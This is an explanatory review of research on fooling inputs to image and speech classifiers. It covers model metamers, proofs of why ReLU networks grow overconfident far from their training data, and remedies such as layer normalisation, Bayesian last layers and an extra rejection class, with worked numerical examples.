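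The sums are the strongest evidence that people heard words, since mishearing either number or the word between them usually gives the wrong answer. If we assume that listeners either understood a sum completely or guessed with a 50% chance of being right, a score of 64.6% means they understood about 29% of the sums. That is far more than the transcripts suggested, though Sphinx still recognised obscured commands much more often.

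Lepori and Firestone's listeners also knew to expect a sum or a well-known phrase. A phone owner who hears a sudden burst of noise has no such hint. These commands therefore seem very hard, but not impossible, to understand.

Listeners may still hear remnants of the words in the obscured commands, because Carlini's method starts with real speech and removes what the recogniser doesn't use. The evolved static, by contrast, did not start from a picture of a robin, so any likeness to one has to come from the search.

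### Noise with the activations of a photograph

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues searched for inputs that reproduce a network's internal response to a particular photograph or recording, rather than inputs that produce a chosen label. They call the results model metamers, after the term in colour vision for physically different mixtures of light that look identical.

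They made a model metamer of a photograph as follows:

1. Give the network the photograph and record all the activations at one stage.
2. Replace the photograph with random noise and record the activations at the same stage.
3. Calculate how far the two sets of activations differ.
4. Change the noise slightly to reduce the difference, keeping the network's weights fixed.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 24,000 changes.

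If A is the list of activations for the photograph and A′ the list for the noise, the difference to be reduced is

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖.

The bars stand for the length of a list, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose a stage has two activations, with A = (3, 4) and A′ = (3, 3). Then A − A′ is (0, 1), which has length 1, and A has length 5, so the difference is 1/5 = 0.2, compared with 0 for a perfect match.

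The search never matches the activations perfectly, so Feather and colleagues used a metamer only if it met two conditions. On three measures of similarity, its activations had to match the photograph's far better than the activations of randomly paired natural inputs matched each other, based on a million such pairs. The network also had to give the metamer the same label as the photograph.

Matching one stage also matches every later one, because each stage in these networks calculates its output only from the output of the stage before. If the photograph and the noise produce the same activations at stage 3, stage 4 receives the same input in both cases and returns the same output, and so on up to the label. Some networks have connections that skip layers, which would let differences between the two inputs bypass a matched layer, so the researchers matched activations only at points where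 all the branches had rejoined.

The photograph and the noise can still produce different activations at earlier stages. Suppose a unit at stage 2 computes −2 for the photograph and −7 for the noise, and the network then replaces negative values with zero. Both become 0, and no later stage can recover the difference. Each stage can remove more such differences, so the set of inputs that share the photograph's activations can grow from one stage to the next but never shrink.

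A metamer matched to a photograph at a late stage of the network gets nearly the same logits as the photograph, so it should get about the same confidence. If the network was confident about the photograph and people can't recognise the metamer, the metamer is a fooling input. It would also be a clear case of excessive invariance.

### What people saw and heard

For the image experiments, Feather and colleagues took 400 photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. Participants saw a photograph or one of its metamers for 0.3 seconds, then a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph, so participants couldn't use one to identify another. About 20 people took part in each experiment. Guessing would give about 6% accuracy. In an earlier laboratory version, people were right about 89% of the time on natural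 photographs.

The researchers tested ten networks with various designs, including five trained on datasets larger than ImageNet. Metamers from early stages generally looked much like the original photographs, and people recognised them. In all ten networks, recognition fell at later stages and was near chance at the last ones. Many of the late metamers looked like noise. The wrong answers showed no reliable pattern, so people weren't consistently mistaking the metamers for something else.

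In the listening experiment, 20 people heard two-second clips and typed the word in the middle of each. They had 793 words to choose from, so guessing would be right about once in 800 attempts. Both networks tested were speech recognisers whose first stage imitates the inner ear. People's recognition again fell sharply for metamers from the networks' late stages, which sounded like noise.

A list of answers helps people who have only a vague clue, as the orange curve shows, and Feather and colleagues note that choosing from 16 categories inflates scores. Their test was also easy because people only had to put the metamer in the same category as the photograph, not find the two identical. Scores near chance on such a test are therefore much stronger evidence that people see nothing useful than a failure to name an image unaided would be.

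### Which kinds of training help?

One possible cause is training on class labels, which rewards a network for keeping only what separates the classes. Feather and colleagues therefore tested four *self-supervised* networks, which learn without class labels, for instance by giving similar features to two crops of the same photograph. Some of these networks had more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages than comparable networks trained on labels, but recognition at the final stages again approached chance.

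Texture bias doesn't explain the result either. Two networks trained on Geirhos and colleagues' redrawn images had metamers as hard to recognise as those of ordinary networks.

Metamers from all five adversarially trained image networks were more recognisable than those from ordinary networks with the same designs. Training with random changes of the same size had no such benefit, so the changes had to be ones that would cause errors. People still recognised metamers from late layers less well than photographs.

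The researchers also tried to make an ordinary network's metamers clearer by adding a penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. This helped people recognise them, but less than adversarial training did. The penalty partly defeats the purpose of the test, because it adds information about natural images that the network itself may lack.

In the speech networks, adversarial changes to the sound wave made metamers more recognisable in four of five cases. The gain was larger when the researchers applied the changes after the stage that imitates the ear.

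### More robust networks did not clearly do better

If adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable by making networks robust (able to keep the right label when someone alters an image slightly), then more robust networks should have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 image networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but most of this came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Feather and colleagues also tested 25 adversarially trained image networks, which varied considerably in robustness, and found a correlation of 0.31 that was not statistically significant (p = 0.099). Because the sample is small, this result is consistent with either a moderate relationship or none.

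One modified version of AlexNet blurs away fine detail before each step that shrinks the image, which prevents distortions called aliasing. Another begins with fixed filters modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex. The two were about equally robust to adversarial examples, and both resisted fooling images better than the ordinary AlexNet, but people recognised metamers from the first much more often than those from the second. Most of the improvement was at intermediate stages, with little at the last ones.

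A network can be robust even if people can't recognise its metamers. Robustness requires the network to give the same label to inputs that look the same to people, such as a photograph of a bear and slightly altered copies of it. A network can label all of these "bear" and also label some kinds of static "bear", because the static is too different from the photograph for this requirement to apply. Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training other than robustness itself makes metamers more recognisable.

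Metamers from networks that did better on unusual images (line drawings, silhouettes and corrupted photographs) were also no more recognisable than those from other networks.

### Other networks cannot recognise them either

Feather and colleagues also gave each network's metamers to the other networks. The other networks generally mislabelled metamers from the late stages of an ordinary ResNet-50, although they all label photographs well. They more often correctly labelled metamers from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 stages of image networks and 144 stages of speech networks, the metamers that other networks labelled correctly were largely the ones that people recognised.

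Any good classifier has to ignore some differences between images, such as which way a bear is facing. If networks in general ignored something that people notice, a metamer that exploited it would fool other networks too. Metamers made from late layers mostly don't fool other networks, so they seem to exploit things that one particular network ignores. Feather and colleagues call these *idiosyncratic invariances* and think that adversarial training removes some of them.

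People might also have idiosyncratic invariances, with each person's visual system accepting its own kinds of noise. If so, the metamers would reflect a property of all recognition systems rather than a difference between networks and people. Nobody can test this with the same method, because it requires a complete record of the activations in a person's brain. Feather and colleagues think this possibility less likely, since fairly modest changes to a network reduce the effect.

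The idiosyncrasies of individual networks can't fully explain fooling inputs, however. Dujmović and colleagues found 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label, yet people did not prefer those labels to plausible alternatives. Evolutionary search selects images that score highly for a class, so it may collect features that many networks associate with that class. A metamer search only has to reproduce one network's activations, and can do so without including anything that another network would respond to.

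### Metamers matched to several networks at once

If late metamers look like noise because they depend on one network's peculiarities, an image that has to match several networks should look less like noise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues tested this idea in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025). Their method changes the image for ten steps to match the photograph's activations in one network, then for ten steps to match the next, and cycles through the group this way for 40,000 steps.

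They matched activations 20%, 50% and 80% of the way through each network, then tested the resulting metamers on about 25 networks that hadn't been used to make them. On average, 42% of the metamers matched at the 80% point got the right label. In most earlier experiments, the figure for late metamers had been below 20%. Metamers from single networks remained unrecognisable, which suggests that the improvement came from combining the networks.

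A group of four convolutional networks produced recognisable late metamers, as did a group of adversarially trained ones. Late metamers from a group of ordinary transformers looked unnatural, and other networks often mislabelled them. Those from a group of robust transformers looked like clear photographs, but other networks still classified them poorly.

Lukas and colleagues did not test people. They relied on Feather and colleagues' finding that other networks' answers predict people's, but that finding came from metamers of single networks and may not hold here. One reason for doubt is that the robust transformers produced clear images. Another is that only 48% of metamers matched at the earliest point got the right label, although early metamers usually look much like the original photograph. Lukas and colleagues accept that small changes can mislead the networks in images that people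 can still recognise easily. The results support the idea that unrecognisable metamers depend on one network's peculiarities, but the 42% figure is weak evidence of how often people would recognise the new ones.

### How the search affects the result

Every photograph matches its own activations, so the matching inputs always include at least one that people can recognise. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* points out that any experiment tests only a small subset of the possible metamers, and that the way researchers generate them can strongly affect the outcome. The networks in Feather and colleagues' study still differ from people, because a network that ignored only what people ignore would have no unrecognisable metamers. But differences in how the search behaved could partly explain why one network scored better than another.

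Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, object that testing people on a network's metamers is an indirect way to learn what human vision ignores. Their method changes a photograph along directions taken from a network's features, making the changes larger or smaller depending on whether a participant can tell the result from the original. People were less sensitive to changes based on early-layer features than to those based on late-layer features. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matches human vision less well in its early layers. This seems to contradict Feather and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things, since a person can easily see that two pictures of a bear differ and still call both "bear".

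Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, reversed part of the metamer search. They looked for images whose activations at a chosen stage differed as much as possible from a photograph's, while the logit for the photograph's class stayed about the same. They searched using an image generator trained on natural pictures, so pure static was unlikely to appear. Twenty-five people then sorted the images into 12 categories.

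People recognised images made with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 more often than those made with an ordinary one, which agrees with Feather and colleagues. More surprisingly, this advantage shrank when the search changed activations at a late stage instead of the pixels themselves, because the ordinary network's images became more recognisable and the adversarially trained network's became less so.

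Tausani and colleagues explain that a metamer search stays close to the photograph's activations, whereas their search moves as far from them as it can while preserving the class logit. The choice of stage also has a different effect in each method. A late metamer has to match the photograph only from that stage on, so its pixels can be almost anything. When Tausani and colleagues changed late activations, they were looking for high-level differences that preserve the class logit. They often found a new viewpoint or several copies of the object, which people can recognise.

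## Why can confidence rise as an input moves away from the training data?

A classifier learns to compare its classes with one another. As an input moves away from the training examples, one class's score can rise further above the others even though the input resembles none of those examples. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a common family of networks, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. But pixel values have a maximum, so the proof only partly explains fooling images, and unfamiliar photographs often lower a network's confidence instead of raising it.

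### Which class is likelier, and how likely the input is

Nguyen and colleagues explained their fooling images by the difference between discriminative and generative models. A discriminative model, such as an ordinary classifier, learns p(y | x), the probability of each label y given the input x. A generative model also captures p(x), how likely the input is to occur.

Suppose a fishery catches two species in equal numbers. One averages 20 cm and the other 30 cm, and the lengths of each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The probability that a fish of length L belongs to the longer species is

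1 / (1 + exp(−0.4 × (L − 25))).

This gives 88% at 30 cm, 98% at 35 cm and nearly 100% at one metre. The calculation is correct if the fish must belong to one of the two species. But a metre-long fish is 14 standard deviations above the average length of even the longer species, so it is almost certainly something else. A model of p(x) would give it a probability close to zero, but p(y | x) doesn't show how unusual the fish is.

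An image classifier divides its input space into regions and assigns each one to a class. Nguyen and colleagues note that a class's region may be much larger than the area its training examples occupy. A synthetic image can therefore lie deep inside the region, far from the boundary with any other class and from every training example. Nguyen and colleagues suggested discounting a label when the input's probability density, p(x), is low, but the generative models of 2015 did not work well enough on ImageNet to estimate it. Hein and colleagues note that some later models assigned high likelihood to unfamiliar inputs.

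This argument doesn't explain why confidence should be high rather than low for inputs far from the training data. Confidence there depends on how the logits behave.

### Near-linear networks and "rubbish class" inputs

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the logits keep growing because networks are too linear. In a linear classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of the input values, so doubling every value doubles the differences between logits, apart from any constant terms. Deep networks are not linear overall, but their designers choose components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train.

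This account was mainly intended to explain adversarial examples. If an image has n values and the weights have an average size of m, shifting every value by ε in the most effective direction changes a linear logit by ε × m × n. With 3,072 values, an average weight size of 0.01 and shifts of 0.03, the logit changes by about 0.9, although no single value changes noticeably.

Goodfellow and colleagues then applied the account to *rubbish class* examples, their name for inputs that belong to none of the classes. They gave several classifiers random images, with each value drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They counted an image as wrongly accepted if any class got a probability above 50%. Each unit in the table's maxout networks outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

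| Classifier | Training data | Noise accepted | Mean confidence when accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network | MNIST | 98.4% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output for each class | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |
| Linear classifier with softmax | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial-basis network | MNIST | 0% | – |

The linear classifier failed often, so the problem does not require a deep network. But the maxout network failed more often and with higher confidence, so a linear response does not explain the whole effect. Softmax also contributes, since the acceptance rate fell by about 30 percentage points when the outputs no longer had to sum to one.

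The MNIST figures need some caution because about two-thirds of the values drawn from this bell curve fall outside the 0-to-1 range of MNIST pixels. The test therefore partly measures what happens when an input is outside the range of possible images.

The networks put the accepted noise into only some of the classes. The MNIST network labelled 45% of it as 5s and none as 8s, and the CIFAR-10 network labelled about half as frogs and none as planes or ships. To get a chosen label, Goodfellow and colleagues adjusted the noise with a single gradient step. On CIFAR-10, the network then gave the chosen class at least 50% confidence in 75% of attempts on average, but in only 25% of attempts for planes. They concluded that Nguyen and colleagues' long evolutionary searches were unnecessary, except perhaps for ImageNet.

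Other researchers have challenged the linear account of adversarial examples. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes two artificial classes of image that a linear classifier separates perfectly. These classes have no adversarial examples, because the usual method of making one produces a genuine image of the other class. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear in the direction of an adversarial example than in a random direction. Both objections concern small changes to real images, so they matter less for inputs far from the data, where the linear account only requires the network to become linear eventually.

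### Why one class pulls ahead without limit

Hein and colleagues proved that this happens in networks built from weighted sums and *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network is *piecewise linear*, meaning that its input space divides into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

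A tiny network with one input, x, and two ReLUs shows the idea. Suppose the logit of class A minus the logit of class B is

2 × max(0, x) − 3 × max(0, x − 4).

Below 0, both units output zero, so the difference is 0. Between 0 and 4, only the first unit is active and the difference is 2x. Above 4, both are active and the difference is 12 − x. Class A leads by 8 at x = 4, the classes are level at x = 12, and class B leads by 10 at x = 22, which gives B a confidence of 99.995%. The slope stays the same after 4, so B's lead grows without limit as x increases. The class that leads far from the data may therefore differ from the one that leads near it.

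The general proof follows the input as someone multiplies it by a growing number α, which moves it along a straight ray from the origin:

1. Each ReLU is either active or inactive. A network with N of them has at most 2 to the power N patterns of activity, so the number of regions is finite.
2. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in the region stays inside it.
3. The ray therefore can't leave a region and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, it eventually enters one that it never leaves.
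4. In that last region, the logit of class k is α × sₖ + aₖ, where sₖ and aₖ are fixed numbers. The class with the largest sₖ gains on every other class in proportion to α, and the constants cease to matter.
5. The confidence in that class is 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−lead) over the other classes). As every lead grows, the sum shrinks towards zero and confidence approaches one.

Suppose there are two classes, and the logit of one exceeds the other's by 0.5 times the input's distance from the origin. The classifier's confidence in that class is 0.62 at distance 1, 0.993 at distance 10 and 0.99995 at distance 20. *Temperature scaling*, a common way to correct overconfidence, divides every logit by the same number. If that number were 10, confidence would still reach 0.993, but at distance 100 instead of 10.

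The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights for the input in any region. With identical weights, neither class's score could grow faster than the other's. The tiny network breaks this condition below 0, where confidence stays at 50% however far x goes. Hein and colleagues find it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would break the condition unless its output were constant anyway. A region that broke it would exempt only the inputs inside that region. The theorem is limited to "almost any" input because two classes can tie for the largest sₖ in a few exact directions.

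### How far is far enough?

The theorem doesn't give the distance at which confidence becomes high, so Hein and colleagues measured it. They took images of uniform random noise and searched for the smallest multiplier that raised a network's confidence to 99.9%. Over 10,000 trials per network, the median multiplier was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Even the networks they had trained to give low confidence on noise eventually reached 99.9%, although the median multiplier for MNIST rose to about 3 × 10¹⁵.

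When pixel values start at 0, multiplying an image by a number above 1 brightens it. Pixel values also have a maximum, and most of the multiplied noise exceeded it and was no longer a valid image. The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly apply to photographs.

Hein and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment and moved any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still got more than 95% confidence, depending on the dataset. With a multiplier of 8.1, this procedure sets about 88% of the colour values to their maximum, which leaves a nearly white image with darker specks. The high confidence on these limited-range images is an experimental finding, which the theorem does not guarantee.

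Distance may not be the main factor within that range. In another test, Hein and colleagues gave the networks smoothed noise, and mean confidence ranged from 46% on MNIST to 83% on CIFAR-10. They then searched for the change to each noise image that would raise confidence most, moving no pixel value by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mean confidence rose to 100% for all four datasets, so a fairly small change in the right direction had as much effect as multiplying the whole image.

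### Networks that the theorem does not cover

Many newer networks use *layer normalisation*, which rescales the activations in a layer separately for each input so that they always have the same average and spread. Doubling a very large input therefore has little effect on the rescaled activations. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that the logits then stay within limits, so confidence can't approach 100% in the way Hein and colleagues describe. Batch normalisation, an older method that rescales activations using statistics from many inputs, doesn't limit the logits in this way.

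Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a related result for idealised, infinitely wide networks. Without layer normalisation, there is always some training set that makes the trained network's average output grow without limit. A single normalised layer, anywhere in the network, prevents this for every training set. When they trained small real networks to fit simple curves, the ordinary network's output continued in a straight line outside the training range, whereas the output of the normalised networks soon levelled off.

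Confidence can be very high even when the logits are limited, because a lead of 10 is enough for 99.995%. ViT-B/16 uses layer normalisation, yet it was the easiest to fool with evolved static of the three networks that Gupta and colleagues tested. Unlimited logit growth can produce near-certainty, but fooling inputs don't depend on it.

### Unfamiliar inputs can also lower confidence

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that as inputs become less familiar, a network's predictions usually move towards the best answer possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, that answer is the frequency of each class in the training data, or 10% each for ten equally common classes. This tendency seems to contradict the theorem. It held across eight datasets of images and text, in tests such as rotating digits further or adding more noise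 to photographs of cars.

Kang and colleagues traced this to the size of the internal signal. A layer's weights respond mainly to the combinations of features that occur in training. More of an unfamiliar input's activity is in other combinations, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the later layers. The network's constant terms then mostly determine the output, and on their own they produce roughly the average prediction.

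Kang and colleagues' finding is compatible with Hein and colleagues' theorem, because multiplying an input by a large number also multiplies its signal. Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis covers only inputs up to a fixed size, while the theorem applies to inputs that grow without limit.

Adversarial digits were also an exception, within the normal range. They produced larger internal signals than the original digits, and their predictions moved further from the average. Kang and colleagues suggest that the search for an adversarial example aligns the input with the network's weights. A search for a fooling input probably does the same, although they did not test one. This would explain why confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar photographs fairly well but fails on optimised inputs.

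The other exception was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. When Kang and colleagues added speckled noise, the network predicted higher ages, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. So noise can move a prediction away from the average if it contains a feature the network uses.

### Networks whose confidence flattens

Confidence does not have to rise far from the data. A *radial-basis network* scores an input by its closeness to stored points, so its response fades with distance in every direction. Hein and colleagues analysed one that stores all the training examples and gives class k the logit

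the sum over all examples l of αₖₗ × exp(−γ × dₗ²),

where dₗ is the distance from the input to example l, αₖₗ is a learned weight, and γ sets how quickly the response fades. Far from every example, all the exponentials are close to zero. The logits are then nearly equal, and softmax gives each of K classes a probability close to 1/K.

They also proved how far is enough. Let A be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every probability is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest example satisfies

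r² ≥ (1/γ) × ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)).

With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, the required distance is about 2.64. Any input further than that from every training example gets a probability between 9% and 11% for each class.

Goodfellow and colleagues' radial-basis network accepted none of the random noise. It mislabelled 55% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test digits. Its confidence could fall this low because its outputs did not have to sum to one.

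The same property makes these networks poor at generalising. A unit that responds only near one stored image doesn't respond to the same object after a significant change, such as a shift in position. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper networks with similar units, and every one that resisted adversarial changes had a high error rate even on its own training data. They describe a trade-off in which linear units recognise more genuine examples but respond too strongly to unfamiliar inputs.

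### Averaging over many possible weights

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) keeps the ReLU network but changes how it produces a probability. Ordinary training gives each weight a single value, while a *Bayesian* network gives each weight a range of plausible values, here described by a bell curve, and averages the resulting predictions. Far from the data, a small difference in a weight makes a large difference to the logits, so the plausible versions of the network give different predictions.

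For two classes, a standard approximation divides the average lead by a quantity that depends on this disagreement:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−lead / √(1 + (π/8) × v))),

where v is the variance of the lead. In a ReLU network the lead eventually grows in proportion to distance and v grows with the square of distance. The top and bottom of the fraction therefore grow at the same rate, and confidence levels off. The table continues the example in which the lead is 0.5 times the distance. The last two columns assume that v is 0.25 times the square or the cube of the distance.

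| Distance | One set of weights | v grows with the square | v grows with the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 82% | 62% |
| 20 | 99.995% | 83% | 59% |
| 1,000 | over 99.999% | 83% | 51% |

The 2020 theorem guarantees the behaviour in the third column. Confidence stays below a fixed limit of less than 100%, but the limit may still be high. Kristiadi and colleagues showed that the guarantee holds even if only the last layer's weights have a range of values, so adding the method to a trained network takes little computation.

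In two-class tests on noise multiplied by 100, ordinary networks had a mean confidence of 98.8% to 100%, while the Bayesian versions had 51% to 68%. Making the networks Bayesian also lowered their confidence on genuine images, for example from 99.9% to 79.4% on a pair of digits.

The theorem covers only two classes, and the results for more classes were uneven. For noise multiplied by 2,000, a Bayesian last layer cut the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%, but the MNIST network's only from 100% to 99.9%. Two versions that made every layer Bayesian lowered MNIST confidence further, to 84.9% and 55.6%. Kristiadi and colleagues had used noise images to choose how widely the weights should vary, so noise was a fairly favourable test.

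The benefit was small for inputs closer to the training data. A Bayesian last layer reduced the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on images of house numbers from 62.5% to 45.9%, but it also reduced confidence on CIFAR-10 photographs. The chance that a random CIFAR-10 photograph would get higher confidence than a random house number rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%.

In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), the same researchers removed the high limit on confidence far from the training data. They added a source of uncertainty equivalent to an infinite number of extra ReLUs, whose variance grows with the cube of distance. Confidence then falls towards an equal share for every class, as in the last column, and the proof covers any number of classes. The basic version adds almost no uncertainty near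 the data, so it preserves the network's accuracy but can't correct false confidence there. A second version applies the same method to the network's internal features to try to improve its behaviour closer to the data.

### An extra class that grows faster

Rashid and colleagues used an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. An extra class added in the usual way is not guaranteed to have the highest logit far from the training data, because its logit grows no faster than the others. They therefore made its logit a weighted sum of the *squares* of the network's final features, using only positive weights. Suppose the final layer has a single feature g, "cat" has the logit 5g, and the extra class has the logit 0.1g². At g = 10 "cat" leads by 50 to 10, at g = 50 the two are equal, and at g = 100 the extra class leads by 1,000 to 500.

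They proved that, with this design, confidence in an original class can never approach 100% as an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. For ReLU networks, they also proved that the extra class eventually has the highest confidence in almost every direction.

To test this, they set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar inputs also passed. When the inputs were noise multiplied by 10,000, ordinary networks accepted at least 99.4% of them on all five datasets, and networks with the squared class accepted none. On six sets of more realistic unfamiliar images and noise, the squared class lowered the average acceptance rate from 51.1% to 6.0% for CIFAR-10 and from 77.2% to 25.9% for CIFAR-100.

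However, the guarantee does not explain the improvement on realistic images. The researchers had trained the extra class on 300,000 unrelated images, and an ordinary extra class trained on the same images did about as well, with 5.7% and 27.5%. Squaring the features solved the problem far from the training data, but most of the improvement closer to it came from training on examples of unfamiliar images.

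Rashid and colleagues did not test inputs optimised to be accepted. Their extra class would probably fail on such inputs because, like a Bayesian last layer, it receives only the network's final features. If a search produces noise with nearly the same final features as a photograph of a bear, as Feather and colleagues' search did for other networks, both methods must give the noise nearly the same probabilities as the photograph.

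## How much of input space does a network accept as a given class?

For any chosen class, a gradient search starting from random noise can usually find an image that a network confidently assigns to that class. Salvatore and colleagues collected up to a million such images per class and measured how widely they spread. For an ordinary network, the images varied in almost every direction of input space, whereas photographs of a class varied mainly in about ten. The researchers concluded that networks accept vastly more inputs than people do, and that this is why adversarial examples exist. Their results show that accepted images lie very close to almost any starting image, but mostly leave open how much of input space these images fill.

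### Defining the region

Salvatore and colleagues call the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class its *perceptual manifold* for that class. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1 and D values per image, it is the set of all images x in [0, 1]ᴰ for which

p(c | x) > 0.9,

where p(c | x) is the network's softmax value for class c. Despite the name, the set need not be a smooth surface, or even a single connected piece.

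Nobody can list every input that a network accepts as a given class, so the researchers sampled these inputs by gradient ascent. They started each search from fresh random noise and stopped once the network's confidence in the class passed 90%.

The 90% threshold is stricter for some networks than for others. Standard CIFAR-10 networks often give at least 95% confidence to photographs they classify correctly, but adversarially trained ones typically give 60% to 70%. An image in the perceptual manifold of an adversarially trained network therefore gets higher confidence than most real photographs of the class.

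### Two ways to count dimensions

The *participation ratio* measures how evenly a set of samples varies in different directions. It uses the eigenvalues of the samples' covariance matrix, which are the variances of the samples along a particular set of perpendicular directions. If these variances are λ₁ to λ_D, the participation ratio is

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

Suppose each image had only three values. The table shows four ways to divide a total variance of 12 among three directions.

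| Variances | Calculation | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 144 / 48 | 3 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 144 / 72 | 2 |
| 10, 1, 1 | 144 / 102 | 1.4 |
| 12, 0, 0 | 144 / 144 | 1 |

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes this measure as a softer version of rank, which counts the directions with any variance. The third row has rank 3, but two of its directions hold little of the variance. The ratio also does not depend on the overall scale of the set, so variances of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04 give 3, just as 4, 4 and 4 do.

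The other measure, *two nearest neighbours*, divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. On a d-dimensional surface, the share of samples for which this ratio exceeds μ is μ to the power −d. The median ratio is therefore 2 on a line, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500, so the observed ratios give an estimate of d. This estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with d. For the networks, the estimates were still rising at a million samples, so they are lower bounds.

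### The measurements

The table covers the most robust networks in the study and three networks with no adversarial training. The researchers tested one of those three, CLIP, at two image sizes. The photographs had a participation ratio of about 10 for a CIFAR-10 class and about 20 for the larger images.

| Network | Values per image | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
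| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | at least 412 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | at least 150 |

The researchers used a confidence threshold of 80% for ImageNet. For CLIP, they accepted an image if its cosine similarity to a caption was at least 0.6, about twice the usual score of a matching photograph. White noise scores about 0.25. The 0.6 threshold would exclude ordinary photographs of cats from CLIP's perceptual manifold for "a photo of a cat".

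As a control, Salvatore and colleagues gave CLIP a string of random letters as a caption. The search succeeded, and the dimensions were statistically indistinguishable from those for real captions such as "a photo of a bedroom". The high dimension therefore does not depend on what the caption means. All the samples looked like noise, so CLIP can match noise to a meaningless caption far more strongly than it matches most photographs to sensible ones.

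The researchers then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds. Samples from a network with 43% robust accuracy still looked like noise, with participation ratios from 1,397 to 3,016 depending on the class. For a network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples looked like a horse, a dog and a deer, and the ratios for those classes were 140, 133 and 80. The researchers judged what the samples looked like by eye and did not test people.

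### From many dimensions to adversarial examples

Salvatore and colleagues suggest that a region which extends in nearly every direction must pass close to every image. A small change could then carry a photograph of a dog into the region for "cat". They illustrate the idea by replacing the region with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that has d dimensions and sits in a D-dimensional space. They place its centre at random and ask how far another random image is from it. The expected squared distance is approximately

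(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii.

The formula follows from the distance between two random images. A colour value drawn at random between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the difference between two such values has a variance of 1/6. Over 3,072 values, the expected squared distance between the image and the ellipsoid's centre is 3,072/6, or 512. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d directions, so the squared distance in those directions, (D − d)/6, remains. In the other d directions, the centre is about √(d/6) away, and the ellipsoid covers R of that distance.

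For the simulation, the researchers drew the radii at random between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3.

| Dimensions of the ellipsoid | (D − d)/6 | Remaining distance, squared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 509 | 0 | 509 |
| 1,000 | 345 | 0 | 345 |
| 2,000 | 179 | 0 | 179 |
| 3,060 | 2 | 11 | 13 |

The total of 13 in the last row is well below the figure of about 50 that Salvatore and colleagues report for a nearly full-dimensional ellipsoid. The formula gives too low a total because it approximates the ellipsoid as a sphere of radius R. A random image differs from the centre by a similar amount in every direction, so it extends beyond the ellipsoid's short axes even though it fits within the long ones. Calculating the distance to the ellipsoid itself gives slightly more than 50, which agrees with the simulation.

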